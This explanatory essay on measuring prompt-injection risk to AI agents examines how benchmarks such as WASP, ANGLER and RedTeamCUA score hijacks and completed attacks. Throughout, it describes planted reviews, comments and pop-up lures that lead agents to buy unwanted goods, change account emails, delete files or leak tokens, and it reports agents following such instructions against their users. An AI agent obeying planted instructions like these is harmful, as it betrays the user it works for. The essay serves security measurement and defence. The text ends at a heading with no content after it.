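# How Simplified Tests Distort Estimates of the Risk from Attacks on AI Agents

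## How attacks on AI agents are tested

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, a browser or a whole computer to take actions for a user over several steps. People use agents to answer mail, compare prices and repair software. Much of that work involves reading text written by strangers, who can slip in instructions meant for the agent. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. To estimate how dangerous it is, they attack agents in controlled settings and count how often the attacks work.

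The shortcuts researchers take when they set up a test can change the count a lot. They may start the agent on the page that holds the attack, or stop scoring after its first wrong move. There is usually a decent reason for these shortcuts, since a lot has to happen between an attacker posting something and a user losing money, and reproducing all of it is slow and expensive.

### The agent loop and the planted review

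An agent works in a loop. Software around the model, called the harness, collects an observation, such as the text of a web page, a screenshot, or the output of a tool. The model reads the observation together with the user's request and writes a reply, a step called inference. The harness extracts an action from the reply, such as a click on a particular button, and executes it. Then the page changes and the loop starts again.

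The model in a browser agent doesn't control the browser directly; a harness carries out the actions it writes. *WebFovea* (2026), which describes an agent that browses by looking at screenshots, lists four conditions that every step must meet to succeed: the harness must understand what the model wrote, the intended action must be the one that happens, the model must learn what actually happened, and the model must be shown whatever it needs to see. Some agents pick from a list of page elements instead of clicking on coordinates. For those agents, *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) identifies an extra stage, candidate resolution, in which the software matches the model's answer to a real element on the page. Failures in this process can also stop an attack. Even if an injection changes the model's output exactly as the attacker wants,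 the agent may still click something other than the attacker's target.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". Earlier work was mostly about users typing hostile prompts directly into a chatbot. The paper pointed out that a model connected to search or email reads other people's text alongside its instructions, with no clear separation between the two, so anyone who can write something the model will retrieve can try to instruct it. The attacker can leave the text on a public page and wait, or email it to the victim. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also defines the attack by a third party's control over a resource the model reads, and notes that the person harmed is often the model's user.

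Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for headphones under $100. The agent searches a shop, opens product pages and reads the reviews. In one review, the seller of a much more expensive pair has written a passage telling AI agents to buy that pair whatever the user's budget. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) uses nearly the same example, with $2,000 headphones, to show where prompt injection begins. A review that orders the model to ignore the budget is in scope, but false praise that would also fool a human shopper is out of scope because it is ordinary deception.

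### What a threat model specifies

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, controls and can spend.

The seller wants a sale, but other attackers' goals can be milder or much worse. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers a recommender that only summarises reviews and cannot buy anything, so an attacker can do little more than push a product up the ranking or disparage a competitor's. At the other extreme, an attacker can get the agent to do arbitrary things, such as signing in to the user's bank and wiring money, which *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* calls control-flow hijacking.

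Attackers can have knowledge of the model and knowledge of the victim's situation. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and code, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs or behaviour, and NIST calls anything in between "gray-box". *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who knows the exact user task, including file names and recipient addresses, from one who knows only the general type of task and needs an injection that works across many tasks. A seller could download an open-weight model, study every parameter, and still not know what the next shopper will ask for.

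Control over content refers to the parts of the agent's environment that the attacker can write. The seller controls the text of one review but can't move the "buy" button, draw a pop-up or delete the other reviews. A test that allows any of these gives a reviewer the powers of the site's owner.

The last part is the attempt budget, the number of tries an attacker gets before the tester records a failure. A seller can post many reviews and wait for many shoppers, but someone emailing a single accountant may get only one chance.

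### What counts as a success

Testers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases they score as successful attacks. This rate depends on which cases they include and what they count as success. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), which trains models to resist injection, reports ASRs from several benchmarks with different criteria for success. On one benchmark, an attack succeeds if a telltale word appears in the model's answer. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tools, it succeeds if the agent calls the malicious tool. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, one rate counts agents that are diverted at any point, and another counts agents that finish the attacker's task.

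Those two WASP figures are a hijack rate and a completion rate. The hijack rate is the share of cases in which the agent starts following the attacker's instructions, whether or not it finishes. The completion rate is the share in which the attacker's goal is achieved in the environment.

The definition of a successful attack can change the attack success rate (ASR) even within one set of runs. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in AgentDojo's banking tasks. The ASR was 48% when partial compliance counted as success and 34% when the attacker's full goal had to be met. One kind of partial compliance was a transfer to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line. The stricter score counts this as a failed attack, although the victim would still lose the money.

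In shopping tests, whether an attack counts as successful depends on the attacker's goal. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) adds an injection to a randomly chosen review of the product the user wants, in order to stop the sale. It counts a success when the agent visits that product's page and then selects something else. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) also plants a review, but counts a success only when the agent buys the particular product the attacker specified. If an agent reads the planted review and buys a product that neither the user wanted nor the attacker specified, the attack succeeds under the first rule and fails under the second. Both rules are reasonable, since ruining a competitor's sale and making your own are different goals, but the two ASRs measure different things.

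*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability has a definite meaning only once the tester has specified the success criteria, the distribution of attack goals and the conditions of the attack. The paper mainly covers jailbreaks, in which people persuade a model to break its own rules, but its argument applies directly to attacks on agents.

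Exposure, meaning how often an agent in ordinary use encounters attacker-planted content, is a separate quantity. Even in a test, the agent may not read what was planted. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that in one WASP task, the user asks for a fixed comment on a software issue, so the agent can post it without reading the description that contains the injection. The task was changed so that the correct comment depends on the description. This is a sensible way to strengthen the attack, but the resulting rate describes agents whose task requires them to read the description.

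### Four factors

A chain of four probabilities connects these measurements to harm:

P(harm per task) = P(agent meets the injection) × P(follows it, having met it) × P(completes the goal, having followed) × P(no safeguard stops it)

The third factor must describe what the agent could do with the safeguards switched off; otherwise the same protection is counted twice. The fourth factor covers everything outside the model's judgement that might interrupt the attack. For instance, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes automated monitors that block attacks, and an agent that pauses for the user's confirmation before completing a purchase.

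To illustrate the chain with invented numbers, suppose 1% of shopping tasks bring the agent to a planted review, and the agent follows the review's instructions 40% of the time. When it does, it gets the wrong headphones to checkout in 25% of cases, and the user absent-mindedly approves half of those purchases.

1% × 40% × 25% × 50% = 0.05%

That is one task in 2,000. A tester who starts the agent on the review page and scores only its first move would report 40%, which is 800 times as high. The 40% is a valid measure of the agent's first move on that page, but it overstates the risk if someone reads it as the chance that a user gets robbed.

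A simplified test can do three things to a factor:

- **Set it to 1.** Starting the agent on the injected page does this to exposure.
- **Hold it fixed.** If every case uses the same page layout or the same attack text, the tester learns the factor's value at a single point and has to guess the rest.
- **Omit it.** A test that ends at the agent's first wrong move contains no information about completion, and a reader who takes its ASR for a rate of harm has silently filled in a 1.

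Setting a factor to 1 can only raise the risk estimate, but holding a factor fixed can raise or lower it. Even implementation details that seem minor can have this effect. Jia and colleagues kept the model and tasks the same and changed only the position of the list of available tools in the model's input. When they moved the list from its usual place to after the newest tool output, the attack success rate on banking tasks fell from 48% to 29%.

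### Attackers choose their targets

Multiplying the four factors gives an exact result if each one is conditional on the factors before it and all four describe the same mix of tasks and attacks. Testers rarely have such numbers. They measure one factor on one set of tasks and take another from a different source. The product can then be very inaccurate because attackers don't spread their efforts evenly.

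As another example with invented numbers, suppose an agent divides its tasks equally between shopping, where it follows 70% of the injections it meets, and calendar work, where it follows 10%. A tester who weights the two equally reports 40%. If 1% of each kind of task met an injection, the agent would follow an injection in 0.4% of all tasks, which is the 1% exposure multiplied by the 40% average. But a seller has no reason to target calendars. If all the injections were on shopping pages instead, 2% of shopping tasks and no calendar tasks would meet one. Overall exposure would still be 1% and the tester's average would still be 40%, but the agent would follow an injection in 0.7% of all tasks.

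Risk analysts debated this problem in terrorism well before AI agents existed. US agencies scored targets by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) argues that the formula does not account for correlations among these factors, and that assigning probabilities directly to an intelligent opponent's actions ignores how the opponent adapts.

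Brown and Cox (2011) give an example in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or partly against both, cutting each toll to 200,000. In the standard analysis, the attacker will pick B, so the defender should protect only against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, in which case the attacker switches to A. Brown and Cox calculate that defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 576,000, even though the defender's initial success probabilities haven't changed.

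Attackers can often test an attack on an AI agent before using it. Anyone who can sign up for the same assistant can try different drafts on their own account and plant only the one that works.

### From a rate to a risk

To estimate risk, even with a correct probability of harm per task, an analyst must multiply that probability by the number of tasks and assess how severe each harm is. If the probability is 0.05%, a million shopping tasks produce 500 bad purchases. At $30 each, these cost users $15,000. If one of the 500 instead empties a $50,000 account, that loss exceeds all the others combined. FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* describes NIST's general method for risk assessment, in which the analyst likewise combines the likelihood of an attack and the likelihood that it does damage into an overall likelihood, and evaluates impact separately.

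An average success rate over different attack goals doesn't show which attacks succeed or how much harm they would do. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released by NIST's AI centre in January 2025, reports an average of 57% over five goals. They ranged in severity from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious script was among the most serious goals and succeeded often. Mass data theft had a low success rate but would still do far more damage than a stray email.

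### Worst case and expected loss

People test agents for at least two good reasons. One is to find the worst that a capable attacker could do, ideally before an attacker finds it. Another is to forecast what users will lose to attacks in ordinary use.

OpenAI describes using its white-box access to its own models to find attacks before they appear in the wild, which is a search for the worst case. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest with the same aim. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one attack worked against every model. That result is enough for a company to decide against relying on the model alone to guard a bank account. Dividing the successes by the attempts would not give a sensible forecast, because the result would depend on how the contestants chose to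 spend their time.

Forecasts of ordinary losses depend on facts that have little bearing on the worst case. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection to any significant degree. If that remained true, exposure to attacks would be low, and this would be the main factor in any estimate of ordinary losses. But it would not reduce the risk to someone whom a determined attacker had targeted.

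A scoring rule that counts partial attacks as successes can strengthen the evidence that a defence works but overstate the damage attacks would do. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tests a defence on WASP and counts any diversion from the user's task as a successful attack, "erring on the side of caution". The defence blocked every attack, and the strict rule makes that result stronger because an agent that is never diverted can't complete the attacker's goal. For undefended agents, attack success rates ranged from 36.1% to 61.1% on WASP's imitation of Reddit. These rates are too high as a forecast of damage because they include agents that were diverted but accomplished nothing for the attacker.

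The opposite mistake is to take a low completion rate as proof of safety. *ceLLMate* (2025), which presents a safeguard that restricts what a browser agent may do, notes that WASP's fixed attacks seldom succeed from start to finish, so they are a weak test of a defence. Its test therefore uses a script to carry out the attacker's actions directly, as if the agent were already fully compromised. This deliberately sets the first three factors to 1, so the test measures only the safeguard, which blocked all 12 attacks. A forecaster would still need estimates of those three factors.

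## Counting a hijacked step as a successful attack: WASP

An agent that takes the first step of an attack doesn't always complete it. It may lose track of what it was doing, return to the user's task or press the wrong button. A tester who stops scoring after the first step counts these failed attacks as successes.

### Scoring the next action

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) built InjecAgent, an early benchmark for indirect prompt injection against models that call tools. In each prewritten transcript, a user asks for something, the model calls a tool to get it, and the tool's output contains the attacker's instruction. The model under test reads the transcript, and the tester scores what it does next. The tools aren't connected to real mailboxes or bank accounts, so calling them changes nothing.

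Tests like this are easy to run, so Zhan and colleagues could include 1,054 cases, with 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools. An agent built on GPT-4 followed the attacker's instructions in 24% of cases, and in 47% when the researchers reinforced the attack. An agent using a fine-tuned GPT-4 did so in only 7.1%.

*Shattering the 99% Security Illusion*, an essay on how people test for prompt injection, reports Alex Becker's objection to InjecAgent. The benchmark alters the list of tools the model can use and inserts tool outputs directly into the conversation. Becker argues that it may therefore measure how faithfully a model follows through on tool calls, rather than how well it resists injection. The conversation shows the model fetching the poisoned text, although it never decided to do so, and the easiest continuation may be to call another tool.

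This is only partly convincing. Agents in ordinary use also receive tool outputs as part of the conversation, and if a model follows instructions in those outputs, the attacker benefits whatever we call the weakness. The tool list seems like the bigger problem. A real mail assistant may lack the tool an attacker needs, so the attack would fail even if the model tried to follow the injected instructions. Supplying that tool in the test can only raise the estimate. The prewritten transcript could raise or lower it, since a model might be more or less likely to follow injected instructions in a conversation it didn't produce.

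InjecAgent can't measure how often attacks achieve the attacker's goal. Some of those goals involve financial or physical harm, which even a fully compromised agent couldn't cause inside the test.

### Running the whole attack

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks from start to finish. The team, mostly at Meta, used working clones of GitLab, where programmers store code and discuss problems with it, and of the forum Reddit. Both clones contained pages copied from the originals and ran on a private server, so an agent could actually delete a project there without hurting anyone.

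The attacker in WASP can open an issue, write a post or leave a comment, as any ordinary user of the sites can. They can't change the page layout, create a pop-up or edit other people's comments, and they have only black-box access to the agent. Evtimov and colleagues complain that earlier tests often gave the attacker much more control. They point out that someone who controls the form fields on a shop's checkout page can collect credit card numbers from every visitor without hijacking an agent. They also object to tests that give the attacker a harmless goal. An agent that prints a boast on the attacker's behalf has followed an instruction it should have ignored, but this doesn't show that it would complete a damaging action.

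WASP has 21 attacker goals, and the team checked that each was achievable on the cloned sites. The 12 GitLab goals include deleting the user's project, making the attacker an owner of it, and sending an access token to the attacker's server. The nine forum goals range from changing the email address on the user's account to downvoting a post. The user's own tasks are tiny. The user asks the agent to comment on a GitLab issue or give it a thumbs-up, or to comment on a forum post or upvote it.

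Pairing goals with tasks gives 24 scenarios on GitLab and 18 on the forum. The team tried two forms of injection in each, for a total of 84 cases. One form states the attacker's demand openly on the page, and the other reveals it only after the agent follows a link. Every case begins by sending the agent to the page with the injection, so the results don't measure exposure.

Evtimov and colleagues scored each run twice. For the hijack rate, a second language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether it had started pursuing the attacker's goal. In one of the worked examples they gave this judge, deciding to click the attacker's link counted as a hijack. For the completion rate, a program checked the website afterwards to see, for example, whether the project was gone.

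The table shows WASP's main results. The counts come from applying the published rates to the 84 cases, and the last column is calculated on the assumption that every completed attack also counted as a hijack.

| Model | Hijacked | Completed | Completed, as a share of hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 72 (85.7%) | 14 (16.7%) | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 43 (51.2%) | 2 (2.4%) | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42 (50.0%) | 3 (3.6%) | 7% |
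| GPT-4o-mini | 28 (33.3%) | 2 (2.4%) | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 19 (22.6%) | 1 (1.2%) | 5% |

All of these agents had some protection. OpenAI had trained o1 to give web content less authority than the user's request, and the other four had an extra instruction warning them about planted commands. The models are now old, and their individual scores matter less than the gap between the columns. The last column is the third factor in the chain from injection to harm. Treating the hijack rate as the completion rate would have overstated completed attacks about fivefold for o1 and about twentyfold for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

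### Security by incompetence

To find out where the attacks failed, Evtimov and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's actions by hand for all 21 attacker goals, with one user task. In nearly half the cases, the agent's first action after reading the injection served the attacker. In some runs it then returned to the user's task. In many others it got confused and clicked on irrelevant things, even while it wrote that it was pursuing the attacker's goal.

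In one run, the user wanted a comment on a GitLab issue and the attacker wanted the user's profile made public. The agent opened the profile settings, as the attacker intended, but then lost track of the attacker's goal and started looking for the issue. It no longer had the issue's address, so it browsed the site without completing either task. The judge counted this as a hijack. The attacker got further in another run, where an agent that was supposed to upvote a forum post instead opened the account settings, replaced the user's email address with the attacker's and saved the change.

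Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence" in their published abstract. The agents were easy to divert but not capable enough to do much damage afterwards, and this protection would disappear if agents became more capable.

Other results in the paper allow a rough check on this explanation. Evtimov and colleagues also gave five of their agent set-ups ordinary tasks on the same two sites, with no attacker present. These tasks were harder than WASP's user tasks, and the agents completed between 2% and 21% of them. If a hijacked agent is exactly as good at the attacker's task as at an ordinary one, we can predict its completed attacks by multiplying its hijacks by its ordinary success rate. This predicts about 25 completed attacks across the five set-ups, and the actual total was 24. Some of this agreement is luck, because GPT-4o working from text alone completed one attack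 when about five were predicted, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed five when one was predicted. The attacker's goals also differ from the ordinary tasks in difficulty. Still, the total is about what you'd expect if incompetence accounted for most of the gap.

The most extreme case was GPT-4o-mini in a set-up that delivered web pages as tool outputs. The injections hijacked it in 45 of the 84 cases, but it never completed an attack. It also completed the user's own very simple task only 30% of the time, compared with 75% in a different set-up.

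### Weak agents or weak attacks

WASP's main results favor the attacker in one respect, because they assume that the attacker knows what the user has asked for and can tailor the injection to it. Evtimov and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested a generic injection. Against Claude Sonnet 3.7, the hijack rate fell from 50% to 32% and completions fell from three to none. Against GPT-4o, the hijack rate fell from 23% to 7%, while completions stayed at one.

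Knowing the user's task therefore inflates the hijack rate considerably, but there are too few completed attacks to tell how it affects completion. A real attacker would probably fall between the two versions. Someone who posts an issue on GitLab can't know what the next visitor's agent will be doing, but commenting on the issue is a good guess.

Other features of the benchmark push the estimate down. In *ceLLMate*, researchers at UC San Diego and their colleagues repeated WASP's measurements and got similar completion rates, below 17% for o1 and below 7% for the other models. Evtimov and colleagues had concluded that the main bottleneck was the agent's capability rather than the strength of the attack. *ceLLMate* instead attributes the low rates to static attacks that modern models increasingly resist, and calls for a benchmark with an adaptive attacker and a much wider range of sites and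 tasks.

How long the low completion rates will last depends on their cause. They should rise as agents improve if weak agents explain them, but if the cause is weak attacks, a more skilled attacker could raise them now against the same agents.

WASP's results give some support to both explanations. With o1, the injection that concealed the attacker's demand behind a link hijacked the agent in 98% of cases and achieved the attacker's goal in 10%. The injection that stated the demand openly hijacked the agent in only 74% of cases but achieved the goal in 24%. Both attacks targeted the same agent, so its competence can't explain why the open one achieved the goal more than twice as often. Claude Sonnet 3.5 showed the same reversal. The concealed demand hijacked it in 86% of cases and achieved the goal in 5%, while the open demand hijacked it in 31% and achieved the goal in 7%. Evtimov and colleagues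 suggest that Claude, which works from screenshots, sometimes couldn't see the whole concealed instruction, so it followed the link but then lacked the attacker's full instructions.

So the hijack rate can exaggerate the risk and, worse, rank attacks in the wrong order. A tester who used it to choose the more dangerous injection against o1 would have chosen the wrong one. The difference for Claude, two completions against three, could easily be chance, but the difference for o1 was larger, at four against ten.

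### The two rates under one name

People who cite or reuse WASP don't always distinguish between its two measurements. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), which studies social engineering against web agents, says that WASP found "attack success rates between 16% and 86%". Those are the hijack rates, and the paper doesn't give the range for completed attacks, 0% to 17%, alongside them.

In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a web agent that writes a complete program for the user's task before it looks at any live page. They report an attack success rate on WASP of 0% for this agent, 25.5% for a conventional agent using a browser, and 16.2% for one that could also call the websites' programming interfaces. They don't specify in the abstract or overview table whether the rates for the conventional agents count hijacks or completed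 attacks. The distinction doesn't matter for their own agent, for which they observed neither. A completion rate of 25.5% would be higher than the overall completion rate of any agent in the original WASP results, while a hijack rate of 25.5% would be near the bottom of the range in those results.

### Clicks and consequences in ANGLER

*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu et al., 2026) measured the two stages again on a larger scale. It used nine simulated websites modelled on services such as Slack, Walmart and YouTube, and ran eight models 100 times on each. Most of its attacks begin with a lure, a button or link that the agent has no need to click. If the agent clicks it, the next page contains further content meant to make the agent finish the attacker's task. Software records whether the agent clicked the lure and checks the website's state at the end of the run, so neither measurement depends on a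 language model's judgement.

| Where the lure appears | Agent clicked it | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 52.4% | 17.1% |
| Warning banner | 47.0% | 17.8% |
| Advertisement | 34.6% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary page content | 25.8% | 15.9% |

Pop-ups look twice as dangerous as ordinary page content when judged by clicks, but almost equally dangerous when judged by outcomes. They seem to be good at getting the agent to click but not especially good at getting it to carry out the rest of the attack. The comparison is rough because Huang and colleagues' attacker learned from earlier runs and chose which kind of attack to try next.

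The averages also hide large differences between models. GPT-4o clicked 83% of pop-up lures, and the attacker succeeded in 42% of its pop-up runs. Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, clicked 69%, but the attacker succeeded in only 8% of its runs. Two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, clicked only 5.4% and 2.3%. For these two, the 52.4% average greatly overestimates even the first step of the attack.

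ANGLER's overall attack success rate of 20.4% calls for even more caution because it includes attacks in which the attacker adds text to the user's request, which nobody can do by posting a comment on a website. These attacks succeeded against GPT-6.1 Sol in 32.5% of runs, while attacks planted in web pages succeeded in at most 0.5%. Almost all of that model's overall rate of 9.7% therefore comes from attacks that involve no planted content.

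The click rate can understate the attack success rate as well as overstate it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never clicked the lures in ordinary page content, yet 2.2% of those attacks succeeded. An agent can evidently achieve the attacker's goal without clicking the lure.

Huang and colleagues also removed parts of their adaptive attacker, one at a time, and tested the weakened versions against Qwen3-VL. The click rate stayed between 39% and 41%, while the success rate fell from 14.6% to between 10.3% and 12.0%. They conclude that adaptation mostly helps an attacker after the first click. This is plausible, but the full version succeeded only 12.1% and then 11.0% of the time when they repeated it, so most of the apparent effect could be ordinary variation between runs.

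### When the first step is the better warning

For someone training a model to resist injection, the hijack rate is usually more useful than the completion rate because it measures the failure they are trying to fix, which is that the model follows instructions from a web page. A low completion rate may only show that the agent is bad at using websites, which is a poor safeguard.

There is also a statistical reason to count hijacks. In WASP, a warning in the instructions to the text-only GPT-4o agent cut hijacks from 27 to 14 and completions from one to none. The drop in hijacks is decent evidence that the warning helped, but the drop in completions is almost no evidence. Even zero completions in 84 independent cases would be compatible with a true completion rate of about 3.5%, which would be far too high for an agent with access to someone's bank account.

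The first step can also do most of the harm. Some of WASP's attacker goals require little more than a downvote or a nasty comment, so an agent that starts on one has almost finished it. Longer attacks can hurt the user even when they fail. Huang and colleagues' agents completed 61.9% of the users' tasks without an attack and 44.4% under attack. Counting only the attacker's successes would miss much of this loss.

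The hijack rate is the wrong number, though, for forecasting stolen tokens or deleted projects. It was about four times the completion rate in one of WASP's set-ups and more than twenty times in others, so no fixed adjustment would correct it. Forecasters need completion rates for the agent people are using, measured again whenever the model or the software around it changes.

Completion rates can also miss harm, depending on when the tester checks. ANGLER counts an attack as successful only if the malicious change is still in place at the end of the run. If an agent made a private profile public and then changed it back, the test would record a failed attack, even though anyone watching could have copied the profile in the meantime.

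## Starting the agent on the injected page: RedTeamCUA

WASP started every agent on the page that held the injection. An agent working for a real user has to find that page first, and some agents fail to. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks from both starting points, so we can estimate how much the shortcut affects the results.

### A desktop joined to the web

RedTeamCUA, from Ohio State University, tests computer-use agents, which operate a whole desktop by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. It connects a virtual Ubuntu machine to private copies of three web services: the file-sharing site ownCloud, a Reddit-like forum, and the Slack-like workplace chat program RocketChat. An attack can therefore begin in a forum comment and end with deleted files on the user's computer, which WASP couldn't show because it was purely web-based.

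The users in these tests ask the agent to find software instructions online and carry them out, for example by installing a package described in a forum post. RedTeamCUA pairs nine such tasks with 24 attacker goals. Each pair has four versions, because the user's request can be vague or detailed and the injection can use code or plain language, for a total of 864 cases.

The attacker can write only where ordinary users can, such as in a comment, a chat message or a shared file, and sees neither the model's weights nor the user's request. But Liao and colleagues assume that the attacker has guessed the request well, so the injection always fits what the user wants from that page. The attacker's goal is to steal, delete, alter or lock files, or to disrupt the machine, for example by filling its disk. Scripts check whether the agent achieved the goal. A language model judges whether the agent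 tried to, and these judgments give an attempt rate, a measure much like WASP's hijack rate.

In WASP, Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed only 7% of the attacks it started. In RedTeamCUA's main test, the computer-use version of the same model attempted the attacker's goal in 64.4% of cases and achieved it in 42.9%, succeeding in two-thirds of its attempts. Many of these goals take a single terminal command, so the agent has fewer chances to make a mistake. Stealing files was harder. Sonnet 3.7 attempted about half of the thefts through ownCloud and the forum, but neither it nor any other agent completed one. The "security by incompetence" that Evtimov and colleagues described in WASP still protected users, but mostly from the more complicated attacks.

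### Two starting points

In early runs, GPT-4o often failed to reach the page with the injection, so those runs couldn't show whether it would resist the attack. Liao and colleagues therefore built a "decoupled" protocol, in which a script performs the opening steps and hands control to the agent once the injected page is on the screen. In their end-to-end protocol, the agent starts from the user's request and has to find the page itself.

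Neither protocol measures how often agents encounter injections in ordinary use, because both plant an injection on the page that the task leads to. The end-to-end protocol differs only in that the agent may fail to reach that page.

The main test used the decoupled protocol. Liao and colleagues then ran 50 of the tasks end to end:

| Agent | Started on the injected page | Started from the user's request |
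|---|---|---|
| Operator | 46% | 10% |
| Operator, all confirmations approved | 94% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 50% |

Operator was OpenAI's computer-use agent, which asked the user to confirm risky actions. At face value, starting the agent on the injected page doubles the attack success rate for Sonnet 3.7 and multiplies it by 4.6 for Operator. Liao and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the agents' limited capabilities, such as their failure to find the right page.

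### How much of the gap is navigation

A careful reader might not take the table at face value, mainly because of how the team picked the 50 tasks.

RedTeamCUA chose the tasks on which attacks had succeeded most often across the agents in the main test. Some of those successes were luck, so rerunning the tasks would probably have produced a lower success rate even from the same starting point. The attack success rate against Sonnet 3.7 was 100% on the chosen tasks, compared with 42.9% on the whole benchmark.

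The decoupled and end-to-end runs may also have differed in the number of tries. In the decoupled runs, an attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three tries, so an attack that works half the time on a single try would count as successful 87.5% of the time. Liao and colleagues don't state how many tries the end-to-end runs had, but they report one outcome per task, which suggests a single try. If so, the end-to-end success rate would have been lower even if the starting point made no difference.

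Other results in the paper allow a rough correction. In the main test, attacks on Sonnet 3.7 worked at least once in 42.9% of cases, at least twice in 32.5% and all three times in 21.6%. The average of those three figures, 32.3%, is the success rate per try. So when an attack worked at all, it worked in about 75% of tries. If the same held for the 50 selected tasks, Sonnet 3.7's decoupled rate would drop from 100% to about 75% per try. The same calculation lowers Operator's rate from 46% to 18%, or from 94% to 54% with all confirmations approved. The end-to-end rates of 50%, 10% and 42% are still lower, but the gaps are much smaller than in the table. These corrections may be too large, since attacks probably worked more consistently on the most vulnerable tasks than on the average one.

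Liao and colleagues read every end-to-end run and recorded why attacks failed, which gives a second way to check the figure for Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 never reached the injection in 15 of the 50 cases. The attack succeeded in 25 of the other 35, or 71%, which is close to the 75% estimated from the decoupled runs. Navigation therefore seems to have lowered the rate from about 71% to 50%, so skipping navigation inflates the estimate by a factor of about 1.4. The rest of the apparent doubling probably comes from the extra tries and the choice of tasks. With only 35 cases, some of the agreement between the two estimates could be due to chance.

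The protocols differed in two more ways. Agents had 10 steps in the decoupled runs and 50 in the end-to-end runs. A short limit can cut off an attack before it finishes, so this makes the decoupled rate too low, especially for attacks with many stages. Liao and colleagues also reworded the decoupled requests so that agents would recognise they were already on the right page. It's hard to know whether this raised or lowered the decoupled rate, but wording can matter a lot. In the main test, a more detailed request cut Operator's ASR from 41% to 21% with all confirmations approved.

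The choice of tasks affects the end-to-end rates as well as the gap. Sonnet 3.7's 50% comes from some of the most vulnerable tasks in the benchmark. If it reached the injection equally often on the rest, its end-to-end rate per try across the whole benchmark would be about 23%, which is 32.3% multiplied by the 70% of cases in which it reached the injection. The 50 tasks almost certainly include no thefts through ownCloud or the forum, since none of those had succeeded in the main test.

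Liao and colleagues used the same 50 tasks to test a warning in the agent's instructions, which cut the attack success rate by nearly half. If they took the rates without the warning from the runs they had used to select the tasks, some of that drop would have appeared even if they hadn't added the warning.

### When agents stop getting lost

Claude Opus 4.5, a later and more capable model, failed to reach the injection in only 2 of 46 recorded cases. The attack succeeded in 38 of the 46, an end-to-end ASR of 83%. Even if it had failed in all four unrecorded cases, the rate would have been 76%. Starting this model on the injected page would have made little difference, since the attack succeeded in 86% of the cases in which the model reached the injection.

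Better navigation explains only part of the rise from 50% to 83%. If Sonnet 3.7 had found the page as often as Opus 4.5 did, its ASR would have been about 68%. Attacks also succeeded more often against Opus 4.5 than against Sonnet 3.7 once the agent reached the injection, but the samples are small enough that this difference could be due to chance.

The end-to-end ASR for Claude Opus 4.6 was 50%, the same as for Sonnet 3.7, but for a different reason. Opus 4.6 detected the injection in 25 of the 50 cases, and the attack succeeded in the other 25. No attack failed because the model got lost or bungled the attacker's task, so detecting the injection was its only protection.

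These comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability, because Anthropic also changed how it trained its models to resist injection. Claude Opus 4, which was more capable than Sonnet 3.7 and had new protections, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 48%. Greater skill and better resistance may have offset each other, or neither may have changed much on these tasks.

The headline rate depends on which models the team had tested by the time of writing. The conference record of *RedTeamCUA* gives end-to-end rates of "up to 50%", while a later version of the paper gives 83%. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026), an audit of published attacks on such agents, lists 42.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 beside 60% for Sonnet 4.5. These figures don't show a rise between the two models, because they come from different tests. The 42.9% comes from three tries per case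 on the whole benchmark, starting on the injected page. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't in that test, and its 60% comes from the end-to-end runs on the selected tasks.

Current agents should get lost even less often. RedTeamCUA's desktop is based on OSWorld, a general test of computer use, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* shows Claude Fable 5 completing 86.0% of its tasks in August 2026. For agents like this, starting on the injected page probably inflates the estimate very little when the page is easy to find. It could still matter in long tasks across many unfamiliar sites.

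A capable agent can also make an attack harder to notice. Whenever an end-to-end attack on Operator or Sonnet 3.7 succeeded, the agent also completed the user's task. The user would find the new package installed and might have no reason to look for missing files.

### The user who always says no

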